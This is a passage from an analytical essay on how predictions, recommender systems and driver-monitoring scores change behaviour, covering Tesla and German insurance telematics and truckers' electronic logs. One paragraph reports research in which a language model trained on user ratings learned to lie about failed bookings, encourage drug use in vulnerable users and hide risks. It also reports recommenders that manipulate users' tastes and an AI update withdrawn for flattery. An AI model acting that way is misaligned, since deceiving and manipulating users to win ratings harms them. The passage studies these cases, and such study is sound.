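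*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, tested his claim about predictability more closely. The simulated users' tastes could drift, and users chose less randomly when their tastes lay in either of two regions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement shifted users' tastes away from their original ones and concentrated them in one region. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. But judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the one-step recommender.

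As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender to also satisfy the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. The value by original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. Few companies would accept that loss unless somebody made them, though the paper calls it slight. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the incentive to manipulate would take effect, and that nobody had yet measured how often manipulation happens in practice.

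Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a smaller simulation in which a program recommends thirty articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Whenever a user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own. The program learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out her views and the second quarter showing her right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. It then showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use the tactic on centrists.

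This result depends on people reacting against opposing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that assumption on a 2018 field experiment on Twitter, which found a clear effect among Republicans but no statistically significant one among Democrats. They also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has earned the most clicks. It earned similar rewards without any deliberate polarising. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the program learned to manipulate people for little extra reward. It also means that, at least in this simulation, a company could forbid the manipulation without losing much reward.

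### Language models and real people

The same question now arises with chatbots, because companies can train them on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first but became manipulative within a few rounds of training. It told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and it learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted that encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were open to this kind of influence, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character, and it treated the other 98% properly.

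Most of this is a different problem from steering, since the model changed its answers to suit people as they were. One of the four settings is closer to steering, because the model learned to change what people did because this improved its later ratings. Users in that setting were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and those who did it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model left out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, and the users in all four settings were language models.

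One example of the milder problem is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company later wrote that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Developers often train AI by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and inferring what they value from the answers. This requires a model of how people choose. In the clearest experiment on real people, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) openly tried to make people's choices fit the model better, instead of taking the more obvious step of writing a better model.

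Volunteers compared short clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains fifty for reaching its goal. Under one model, people prefer the clip that collects more points. Under another, they prefer the clip with the better decisions, even if the points come later. The researchers tried to make the volunteers' answers fit a chosen model by showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to follow it, or changing only the wording of the question.

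Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their answers close to either model. New wording worked only for some models in some settings. But in a follow-up, volunteers who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the models at all. The researchers suspect the volunteers were tired.

This is good evidence for premise 2, since the fit improved when only the people had changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even a perfect account of how people choose might not be enough, because developers may want people to choose in a way that suits a more convenient algorithm. Still, the volunteers knew they were following instructions, and the aim was to change how they expressed their preferences without changing the preferences. The task was also a simple game. Drivers and pedestrians have their own reasons for what they do, and would probably take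 more persuading.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some predictions change people's behavior in ways that make the predictions wrong. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes an app company that tries its model on selected users in San Francisco and wants to know how badly the model might perform across the Bay Area. A small trial could easily mislead the company, because a few diverted cars don't cause a jam.

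The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be correct after everyone has heard it. At least one such forecast always exists if the forecast and the result both lie between 0 and 1 and a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

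Suppose congestion on a road, measured from 0 to 1, equals 0.9 minus 0.8 times the congestion the app forecasts. If the app forecasts 0.1, many drivers take the road and congestion reaches 0.82. If it forecasts 0.5, congestion is exactly 0.5. The company can find this accurate forecast by learning how drivers respond, without making anyone more regular. It can also approach 0.5 simply by forecasting each day the congestion of the day before. Starting from 0.1, its next forecasts would be 0.82, 0.24 and 0.70, moving closer to 0.5 each time.

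Self-defeating forecasts limit steering but do not rule it out. When performative risk is split into terms, they make the steering term positive, so an operator that ignores people's reactions has a higher error than its old data suggested. People who game a score can have the same effect. An operator with enough control could still avoid the problem, for example by sending different drivers down different roads.

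Not every prediction about people is performative. An insurer's estimate of next year's claims changes no driver's behaviour if the insurer keeps it private and it affects no premium. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, maintains that predictions are performative whenever they concern people, which is too broad; Grunberg and Modigliani had already distinguished public forecasts from private ones.

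### Evidence from working platforms

Experiments on real platforms show that operators can change people's behavior, though sometimes only slightly. Shmueli and Tafti cite a 2014 study in which Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. Such a small shift (*d* in the formula) could still matter to an advertiser across a whole population, but it would hardly improve a prediction about any one person.

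Position on a screen has larger effects. Using data on search advertising, Hardt and colleagues calculate that a search company could move an ad and raise its clicks by at least 4.8 per thousand showings, from about 23 to about 28, an increase of 21%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention a randomised experiment on search that works through a browser extension, so researchers can now run such tests without a company's help.

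Neither kind of study measures whether people became more predictable. Moving an ad up the page changes what people click, which could make the company's forecasts better or worse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of more recent research, reports a clear shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets. For now, the claim that platforms make people more predictable in order to predict them better rests on algebra, simulations and the incentive Zuboff describes. The evidence on how monitoring affects drivers is separate.

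Outsiders may be able to learn more from a platform's ordinary records. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines the steerability of consumption as how much people's average consumption would change if the platform took one action instead of another. Steerability is hard to estimate because recommendations depend so closely on what users have already watched that an investigator can seldom find two groups with the same history who got different recommendations.

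Cheng and colleagues suggest using outside events to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of people's existing interests. A jump in the price of Bitcoin, for example, sends people to videos about cryptocurrency, and the platform then changes what it recommends. The method needs enough such shocks and a platform that reacts to them. Even a good estimate would show only how much people changed. To find out whether they became more like the platform's forecasts, an investigator would also need the forecasts, which companies seldom publish.

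## Legibility: turning people and their acts into records a machine can use

An insurer cannot predict or reduce hard braking until something records it as a number. Legibility is the degree to which records capture people and their acts in standard categories that an administrator or a machine can process. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott used it for the way states arrange a population so that officials can tax and conscript people and prevent rebellion. Officials first agree on a unit, then classify every case by it, then add up the cases. Similarly, a telematics app defines a harsh stop, checks each stop against that definition and adds up the harsh stops each month.

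Scott's first case is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot to mark every tree with a nail in one of five colours, according to its size. He then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over from the number the assistants had started with. Mathematicians worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, so foresters could estimate a whole forest's yield from tables. The tables left out the fodder, medicines and kindling that villagers took from the same forest.

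The foresters then planted new forests to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and set out conifers, mostly Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. The forecasts improved because the trees had changed, so this was steering. The first crop took up to eighty years and grew very well, partly because it lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Anyone who checked the forecasts during that time would have concluded that the method worked. Later crops were 20 to 30 percent smaller. Storms flattened trees of the same age together, and pests that specialise in spruce multiplied. Foresters put out nest boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed, and schoolchildren looked after imported ant colonies.

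Permanent surnames are Scott's clearest example of a record that changed people. Most Europeans had none until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence tried to register its subjects and their wealth in 1427, a typical Tuscan gave his own name, his father's and perhaps his grandfather's. Some of the surnames in the register may have existed only there.

In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, issued a catalogue of surnames and gave each town a few pages of it, so whole towns got names starting with the same letter. Teachers had to forbid their pupils to use any other name, and officials had to reject any document without the new names. Clavería expected to spend up to 20,000 pesos and collect at least 100,000 more in taxes each year. By the twentieth century most Filipinos had the names he had chosen. But local officials had rarely written down the old names,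 so the state could no longer easily trace property and tax records back to before the change.

### Watching an activity and reorganising it

Clavería had changed what Filipinos had to do to file a petition or sell land, so he did not need to watch them more closely. The computer scientist Philip Agre drew a similar distinction for computing in *Surveillance and capture* (1994). In the surveillance model of privacy, somebody watches secretly, like the secret police or Orwell's Big Brother. In the capture model, an organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens.

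Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages and uses a library as an example:

1. **Analysis.** An analyst reduces borrowing to a few elements, such as readers, books, loans and returns.
2. **Articulation.** She writes a "grammar" that covers every permitted sequence of actions. A book cannot come back before it has gone out, for instance.
3. **Imposition.** The library makes readers keep to the grammar, perhaps with a theft detector and a guard at the door.
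4. **Instrumentation.** Bar codes and scanners record each step.
5. **Elaboration.** The library, or somebody else, finds further uses for the records, from quality control to marketing and surveillance.

Electronic logs have since brought truckers under a similar regime. According to *'AI' and the quest to redefine workers' autonomy* (Horning, 2023), this monitoring makes the work itself more machine-readable.

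An ordinary telematics box skips the third stage. The driver can brake however she likes, and the insurer treats sudden deceleration as a rough sign of careless driving. Agre thinks such rough signs are acceptable when mistakes do little harm. He describes a public display that used passers-by's head movements to estimate what interested them. Once people noticed this, they wanted to know which movements had which effects so that they could control the display, and head movements began to turn into commands. Similarly, once a driver knows that braking affects her premium, braking becomes a way to influence what she pays.

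### One crossing, four separate things

A man called Tom crosses Mill Street at 6:10 a.m. while the pedestrian light is red. A baker opposite *sees* him. If she knows that he is Tom from the flat upstairs, she has also *identified* him, but there is still no record. A city camera may *record him in a category*, "red-light violation, 06:10, Mill Street", without anyone knowing who he is. If the city then posts him a fine, it has *sanctioned* him.

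Fining Tom requires knowing his name, but some sanctions would work without it, such as a loudspeaker that blares at everyone the camera logs. These differences also matter when choosing a remedy. Blurring faces in the footage would protect Tom's identity and still let an engineer count violations, which might show that the light keeps pedestrians waiting too long. Abolishing the fine would leave the record, which a later government could use.

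### What is missing from the record

The label "red-light violation" applies to Tom whether the street was empty, he ran in front of a bus, a police officer waved him across or he was pulling a toddler out of the road. Scott points out that officials have no interest in describing a whole social reality, nor should they. An engineer counting violations can ignore these differences, but a court deciding on a fine needs to know about them, and the automatic record doesn't include them.

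Harsh braking raises the same problem. Tesla, which sells car insurance as well as cars, publishes the formula for its driver score. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines hard braking as slowing at more than 0.3 g, which means losing more than 6.7 miles an hour in one second. The formula uses the time spent braking this hard as a percentage of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g. It doesn't account for why the driver braked, so stopping hard for a child counts the same as any other hard stop. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* warns drivers not to hesitate in such an emergency to protect their score.

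Tesla can reply that it fitted the formula to more than 22 billion miles of driving. Careful and careless drivers alike may have to brake for a child who runs into the road, but someone who brakes hard every day is probably following too closely. The percentage may therefore predict collisions well across a fleet, even though it unfairly penalizes a driver who brakes hard to avoid hitting a child.

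What gets recorded about a driver at a yellow light depends on who keeps the record. In an October 2021 post that Teslarati reprinted, a driver complained of losing points for braking hard at two yellow lights but none for speeding up at a third, which had felt more dangerous. InsideEVs' *Tesla Safety Score Needs Work* describes a filmed test drive in which the driver lost points for braking, turning and following, but not for speeding or ignoring red lights. An insurer may log harsh braking if a driver stops hard at a yellow light, while the city may log a violation if she carries on and the light turns red. If the yellow phase was too short, neither record might show it.

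Electrek reported that Tesla later stopped deducting points for hard braking at yellow lights, although drivers still lose points if the car's cameras fail to detect the light. Tesla had changed its measure to fit good driving, rather than pushing drivers to change how they brake at yellow lights. Its current formula includes speeding but still has no term for red lights.

### Playing to the measure

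Unlike the trees that foresters counted, drivers can find out what is being measured and change their behavior. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that using a measure for control also corrupts the activity it was meant to monitor.

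*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the game, a "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance raises *f* by 2, so a rejected person changes her features only if she can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it on their original features.

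Suppose an insurer has 120 customers who each brake hard between one and twelve times a month, with ten customers at each number. Those with five or fewer hard brakes are the good risks. The insurer announces a $60 discount for anyone with five or fewer. For a driver, keeping one hard brake off the record is as much trouble as losing $15.

| Hard brakes before the rule | Cost of getting down to five | What the driver does |
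|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | nothing | carries on and gets the discount |
| 6 | $15 | moves to five |
| 7 | $30 | moves to five |
| 8 | $45 | moves to five |
| 9 | $60 | carries on, since she would gain nothing |
| 10 to 12 | $75 to $105 | carries on |

Eighty drivers now get the discount, though only fifty are good risks. The rule classifies 90 of the 120 drivers correctly, but it would have classified all of them correctly if nobody had known about it. Forty drivers have exactly five hard brakes, and nobody has six, seven or eight. This shows how legibility can work against predictability. The record has become more regular, but it predicts claims less well because a driver with five hard brakes may be one who would otherwise have had eight.

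The insurer could respond by lowering the limit to two. A driver with five would spend $45 to reach it, while a driver with six would have to spend the full $60 and would not bother. The rule would again sort everyone correctly, but thirty good drivers would have spent a total of $900 to prove they were good.

Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost function has a fairly simple structure, as it does here. Without that structure, the search can become impractically slow. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats the game as a case of performative prediction, likewise calls finding the best rule computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Their cost function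 reflected that some features are hard for a spammer to fake because, for instance, removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of the message.

In the game, every change is cosmetic, which is too pessimistic for driving. Someone who goes from eight hard brakes to five by leaving a longer gap to the car in front is safer. Much depends on whether honest improvement is easier than faking it. Tesla advises drivers to brake early and keep their distance, but drivers can also improve their percentage in an easier way. Suppose a driver spends 100 seconds of her day slowing by more than 0.1 g, including two seconds of hard braking. Her figure is 2%, and if everything else is perfect, version 2.2 of the formula gives her a score of 88. If she brakes gently for another 100 seconds, the figure falls to 1% and the score rises to 95, even though she has made the same hard stops and driven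 further than she needed to.

Some drivers have described ways to raise their safety scores without driving more safely. On an owners' forum, in the thread *the unsafe braking score I receive for actually stopping for yellow lights*, one recommends an extra drive as a "trick" for diluting a hard stop. Another, quoted in Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes*, said he improved his score by circling the block before going home and by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed on red. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, who may have been joking, and they don't show how common such behaviour is. Britain's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851 and charged households by the number of windows, provides better evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a measure. Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, found in local tax records that people had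 reduced their number of windows to avoid the tax. They boarded up windows and built houses with very few, and their health suffered.

Under the latest version of Tesla's *Safety Score*, drivers can also improve their record by using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives while a person watches over it. Every mile driven with the software scores 100, however the mile actually went, so a driver who scores 80 on her own gets 90 if she hands half her miles to the software. Gigerenzer expects people to give up driving because AI needs predictable roads. Tesla's scoring rule gives them a reason to do so whether or not he is right.

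Operators often try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Secrecy also conflicts with the transparency that Gigerenzer wants to make a human right. A driver who can read the scoring formula can challenge an unfair deduction, but she can also see which kinds of extra braking would raise her score.

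### The case for records

Legibility has large benefits, and Scott lists many of them himself. A state that doesn't know who lives where cannot vaccinate everyone or direct relief to the poor. The Centers for Disease Control identified Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS through records from a network of hospitals. Records can also protect the people in them. A medieval taxpayer who had to pay had good reason to want the clerk to identify him correctly, so that he wouldn't be charged twice.

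Road safety depends on records just as much. Logs of each time a Waymo car entered a closed lane showed regulators that the company's software fixes had failed. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, federal investigators learned from its data that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Without that data, they would have had to rely much more on Uber and the operator in the car.

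Some critics think Scott gives too little weight to what happens to people the state cannot see. In Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong gives the example of Flavius Apion, a great landlord under the Roman emperor Justinian. Apion's thugs beat tenants who displeased him, and DeLong doubts that the tenants felt liberated by the emperor's inability to see clearly into the countryside.

DeLong is right that being invisible to the state can leave people at the mercy of whoever is powerful locally. Scott largely concedes this, writing that local knowledge often goes with domination and exclusion. But Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so better records would have gone first to the man the tenants needed protection from. Police body cameras raise the same problem, because the footage is useful for holding an officer to account only if someone outside his chain of command can get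 it.

Scott describes a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map combined the city's population and business registries with a compulsory registration of Jews, and it helped the occupiers round up the roughly 65,000 people they eventually deported. Scott notes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed them, but people who give their details to a registry cannot know who will control it later. A driver who accepts a braking log for a discount has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since the log may reach a data broker as well as an accident investigator.

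## What monitored drivers do

Premise 3 is that monitoring people and attaching sanctions to the record makes their behaviour more regular. Car insurers and haulage firms have done both for years, which provides evidence for testing the premise. Researchers can measure whether drivers' average behaviour changed, whether the spread around that average shrank, and whether the change lasted after monitoring stopped. They mostly report the average, although predictability depends on the spread.

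### A month under a driving score

In the scheme that Gigerenzer describes, a driver starts each month with 100 points for each of four features. The driver loses 20 points for the first harsh acceleration and 20 for the first time over the speed limit. At the end of the month, the insurer weights the remaining points for each feature and adds them up. Harsh acceleration and braking carry the most weight, followed by speeding.

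Germany's first telematics tariff, S-Drive, worked in much the same way. *Pay as you drive* (Lüdemann, Sengstacken and Vogelpohl, 2014) lists its four part-scores as speed, driving style, night driving and city driving. The table scores one driver's month on these features. The weights are illustrative and follow Gigerenzer's order. The example assumes that a second harsh event loses the driver as many points as the first, and that a daily commute through town loses half the city points.

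| Feature | What the box recorded | Points left | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | two harsh events | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Speeding | one event | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Night driving | none | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| City driving | daily commute | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **73** |

One more hard stop would lower this driver's score by 8 points, while giving up city driving altogether would raise it by only 5. The score depends on how many events the box records, not on when they happen, so two hard stops on one Monday count the same as two a fortnight apart. She can therefore raise her score without her driving becoming any more consistent from week to week.

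The money at stake was small. A good annual score earned an S-Drive customer 5% off the next year's premium, and a bad score cost nothing extra. But the box cost €71.40 a year, so the discount covered the fee only if the premium was at least €1,428. The fee also paid for an automatic emergency call and a way to trace a stolen car.

Allianz publishes the scoring weights for BonusDrive, its German telematics tariff, in a July 2024 customer guide. Braking counts for 30% of the score; acceleration, cornering, and the choice of route and time count for 20% each; and speeding counts for 10%. If Allianz marked each criterion out of 100, a driver who got zero for speeding could still score 90 overall. On stretches of motorway without a speed limit, the app treats 150 km/h or more as too fast, so a driver can lose points for driving at a legal speed.

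Allianz turns the scores into monthly medals worth up to three points each, and 27 points in a year earn the largest bonus, 30%. A driver who wins gold in each of the first nine months has already earned that bonus, so it gives her no reason to keep scoring well in the last three, although the app still records her driving.

### What the scores leave out

Gigerenzer complained that almost no tariff counted texting, and the five criteria in Allianz's guide still leave it out. HUK-COBURG's rival German tariff now counts chatting, surfing and phoning without a hands-free set, according to its terms, *Telematik Plus Bedingungen für Ihr Auto* (2026). HUK-COBURG also tells customers to drive only when fit, but none of its listed criteria measures alcohol. No score in these tariffs gives credit for letting a cyclist go first.

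HUK-COBURG names its criteria but doesn't disclose the exact limits, partly because precise thresholds might lead drivers to make risky manoeuvres. *Verbraucher-Scoring* (Gigerenzer, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a score is meant to steer behaviour, people must at least be told which behaviour earns points, since they can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. HUK-COBURG meets that standard but not the stricter one in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* (Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner, 2018), which calls for companies to disclose every feature and its weight.

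They answer the worry that people will game a score by distinguishing features that cause an outcome from features that only signal it. If a health insurer rewards people for joining a gym, they can join and never go. If it rewards exercise, they can improve their score only by exercising, which is what the insurer wanted. On this view, gaming is a problem only when a score relies mainly on features that do not cause the outcome.

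Speeding passes this test because driving fast makes crashes more likely and more severe. Hard braking is more doubtful because it can also prevent a crash. One of 19 drivers interviewed for TH Köln's *Telematik-Tarife mit Bonus-Malus-Modell auf dem Prüfstand* (2025) admitted sometimes driving through late-amber or red lights to avoid braking. The interviews date from 2021, and the researchers say they cannot tell how common this is. Some drivers also complained that other motorists honked at them when they drove the way the score rewards.

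Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner say that any company using a score to predict behaviour should show that the score predicts it, and any company using a score to steer behaviour should show that people change. On prediction, two committees of the German association of actuaries concluded in *Telematik in der Kfz-Versicherung* (2021) that nobody had yet satisfactorily shown that telematics data describe insurance risk better than existing methods. Most German tariffs at the time offered an initial discount with no further conditions, which can reward customers for signing up but not for how they drive.

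### Safer driving or safer drivers?

The American evidence is much stronger. Nine of the ten largest insurers in the United States offer telematics, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. Most make it optional and give an immediate discount of 10% or 15% for signing up. Since careful drivers have more to gain from signing up, monitored customers would probably crash less often than others even if monitoring didn't change how they drove.

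Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated the two effects using records of more than a million customers of one large insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their cars for up to six months. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when it recorded something that would count against them. At the end, the insurer adjusted their renewal price, giving an average discount of 7%, and the device was removed.

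Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims while the device was in the car with her claims over the following year, using unmonitored customers to adjust for general trends. Monitored drivers each made 0.009 fewer claims in the monitored half-year than in later half-years, or 23% fewer. The device ran for only 142 days on average, so they calculated that a full half-year of monitoring would cut claims by about 30%.

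In that first half-year, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar cars, ages and records. About 64% of this gap, or 0.009 claims, came from people driving more safely while monitored. The other 0.005 came from safer drivers choosing to be monitored. An insurer that only compared the two groups would have overstated its device's effect by more than half.

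The 30% figure includes only improvement that did not last. Jin and Vasserman could not see how these customers' claims had changed before they joined, so they could measure the improvement only by how much claims rose after the device was removed. Any lasting improvement from learning to drive better would have looked like self-selection. They used old speeding violations to look for such learning and found no clear sign of it.

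Drivers are also unlikely to have crashed as often as before and hidden it, because the study counts liability claims, which involve somebody else, and the insurer did not use the monitoring data to handle claims. Other drivers might not respond in the same way. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. They think people who refused may be less able to change how they drive, in which case a compulsory scheme would have a smaller average effect than 30%.

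### Fewer claims and steadier driving

Jin and Vasserman did not test whether individual drivers became more regular. Their model assumes that claims follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare, independent events, in which the variance equals the average. If a driver's expected claims per half-year fall from 0.05 to 0.035, the variance also falls by 30%, and so does the part of the insurer's squared error that is due to chance.

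However, she has become harder to predict relative to the cost of insuring her. The standard deviation of her number of claims was about 4.5 times the average before and is about 5.3 times the average now. The average customer in the study files a liability claim about once in ten years, far too rarely for claims to show how steadily she drives.

The insurer learned a good deal about its customers from the monitoring. In the six months after the device was removed, a driver whose score had been one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims, even though everyone had been on their best behaviour while monitored. For this insurer at least, that answers the German actuaries' doubt. The monitoring stopped influencing how people drove once the device was removed, but the insurer could keep using what it had learned to set prices.

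An essay in the online magazine Real Life argues that insurers use such devices to turn customers into the kind they prefer, as well as to price them. That probably wasn't this insurer's main aim, since it removed the device after six months. Still, Jin and Vasserman estimate that safer driving during those months accounts for nearly two-thirds of the combined benefit to customers and insurer. The essay's argument fits newer tariffs better. The German apps keep scoring for as long as the customer keeps the tariff, so the incentive to drive well returns every year.

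Hard braking happens often enough to show how people drive from day to day. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studied customers of a US insurer who accepted a similar device. In the version published in 2019, the customers' daily number of hard brakes fell by an average of 21% after six months, while their mileage did not clearly change. Drivers therefore seem to have driven differently rather than just less, which is consistent with the drop in claims.

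The insurer could count hard brakes only while its device was installed, so the comparison starts with each driver's first days with the device. If a driver was already being more careful in those days, the comparison understates her improvement. It also can't show how she braked after the device was removed. The 21% is an average across drivers, so it doesn't show whether each driver's braking became more consistent from week to week.

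### Paying people to put the phone down

A randomised trial avoids self-selection within the group that takes part. Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, recruited 1,653 customers of the insurer Progressive who held their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. A phone app already monitored all of them. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups for ten weeks.

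All five groups of drivers received information about the risks of handheld phone use, and the control group got nothing else. A second group also got a phone mount. A third got a mount, tips and an exercise in which drivers committed themselves to hands-free driving. A fourth got all of this, and its members also had weekly goals and competed with other drivers. The fifth got the same as the fourth and could also win money. The fourth group used handheld phones 20.5% less than the control group, and the fifth used them 27.6% less. A 27.6% reduction would cut six minutes of handheld use per hour to a little over four.

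Both groups kept up the improvement for the 25 to 65 days left in their insurance rating period. This fits premise 3 better than the rebound in claims that Jin and Vasserman found, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because here the app was still recording after the games and payments ended. The app also monitored the control group, so the trial measures what competition and money add to monitoring, not the effect of monitoring itself.

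A fall of this size in the average could leave drivers more alike or less alike. Suppose ten drivers each hold a phone for five minutes an hour. If all ten cut down to three and a half minutes, the average falls by 30% and they remain identical. If three stop completely and the other seven don't change, the average also falls by 30%, but the variance between drivers rises from zero to 5.25. An insurer with one prediction for the whole group would then make larger errors than before, unless it noticed who had stopped.

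The clearest evidence of a smaller spread in speeds comes from a trial in the Swedish city of Lund, which Várhelyi and colleagues published in 2004. In 284 vehicles, the accelerator pedal resisted when the driver reached the speed limit, though drivers could override it by pressing harder. Average speeds fell, and speeds varied less. The pedal made speeding take more effort in the moment and involved no score or discount, so the trial is good evidence that an operator can make drivers more regular (premise 2), but weaker evidence that watching and rewarding them will do so.

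### Cameras in the cab

Employers can require monitoring of people who would never sign up for it. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (Bell et al., 2017) tested two versions of in-vehicle monitoring at an American trucking company and an oil and gas support company. The study came from the federal institute for occupational safety, which had no device to sell. It covered 315 vehicles over about two years.

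In one period, a light in the cab warned drivers immediately after a harsh manoeuvre. Their risky driving did not fall significantly more than the control group's. In another period, supervisors also reviewed video of the drivers' behaviour with them and coached them. The odds of risky driving then fell by about half relative to the control group. A company that buys the cameras but doesn't coach its drivers may therefore get very little benefit from them.

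Newer cameras film the driver as well as the road, using software that detects closing eyelids. *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations* (Fitzharris et al., 2017) compared periods when such a system recorded silently with periods when it sounded an alarm. The alarm cut the rate of fatigue events by 66%. When the company was also told about each event and contacted the driver, the reduction was 95%.

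One of the researchers worked for the system's maker, and the study did not randomly assign drivers to receive alarms, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain. The direction of the effect is still believable, because an alarm can wake a driver who is nodding off, and a phone call can get him to pull over before it happens again. Neither requires him to change how he usually drives. A sleeping driver is about as unpredictable as a driver can be, so keeping drivers awake improves both safety and predictability.

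### The truckers' electronic log

American truckers offer the largest test of compulsory monitoring. Federal rules generally limit freight drivers to 11 hours of driving, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, before they must take 10 hours off. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, and many called the logs "comic books". Since December 2017 most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began in April 2018.

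*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses federal inspection and crash records to compare smaller firms that had to start using monitoring devices with the largest firms, most of which had installed them years earlier. Violations of the hours rules roughly halved, with the largest improvement among small operators. Crashes did not fall, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving among small operators, including more speeding.

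The likely reason is that most truckers are paid by the mile. A driver with a paper log who lost two hours in traffic could drive two hours longer and falsify the log. With an electronic log he has to stop on time, so he can protect his income only by covering more miles in each hour. The rule is meant to keep tired drivers off the road, but it limits only their hours, and electronic logs enforced that limit without changing the pay that encourages long days.

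This is not a randomised trial, and inspectors' records partly depend on where inspectors choose to look. A modest safety benefit could also be hard to detect in the first months' crash figures. But if fatigue from illegal hours had been causing a large share of truck crashes, halving the violations should have noticeably reduced crashes.

The electronic log probably made working hours more regular, because it shortened the longest days. The old paper logs would not have shown this improvement, since drivers who falsified them recorded stopping at 11 hours however long they had really driven, which made their hours look very regular already. Speed may have become less regular, since a driver who is behind schedule now has more reason to hurry than one who is on time. Nobody can say whether the new habits would outlast the monitoring, because the mandate is still in force.

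### What truckers do about it

Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, began interviewing truckers in 2011, well before the mandate, and later interviewed managers and inspectors. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) explains much of what the crash figures don't. Truckers often wait for hours at a warehouse, usually without pay, while somebody loads or unloads the truck, and the 14-hour window keeps running. A driver who feels tired in the afternoon may then skip a nap because it would use up time he needs for driving.

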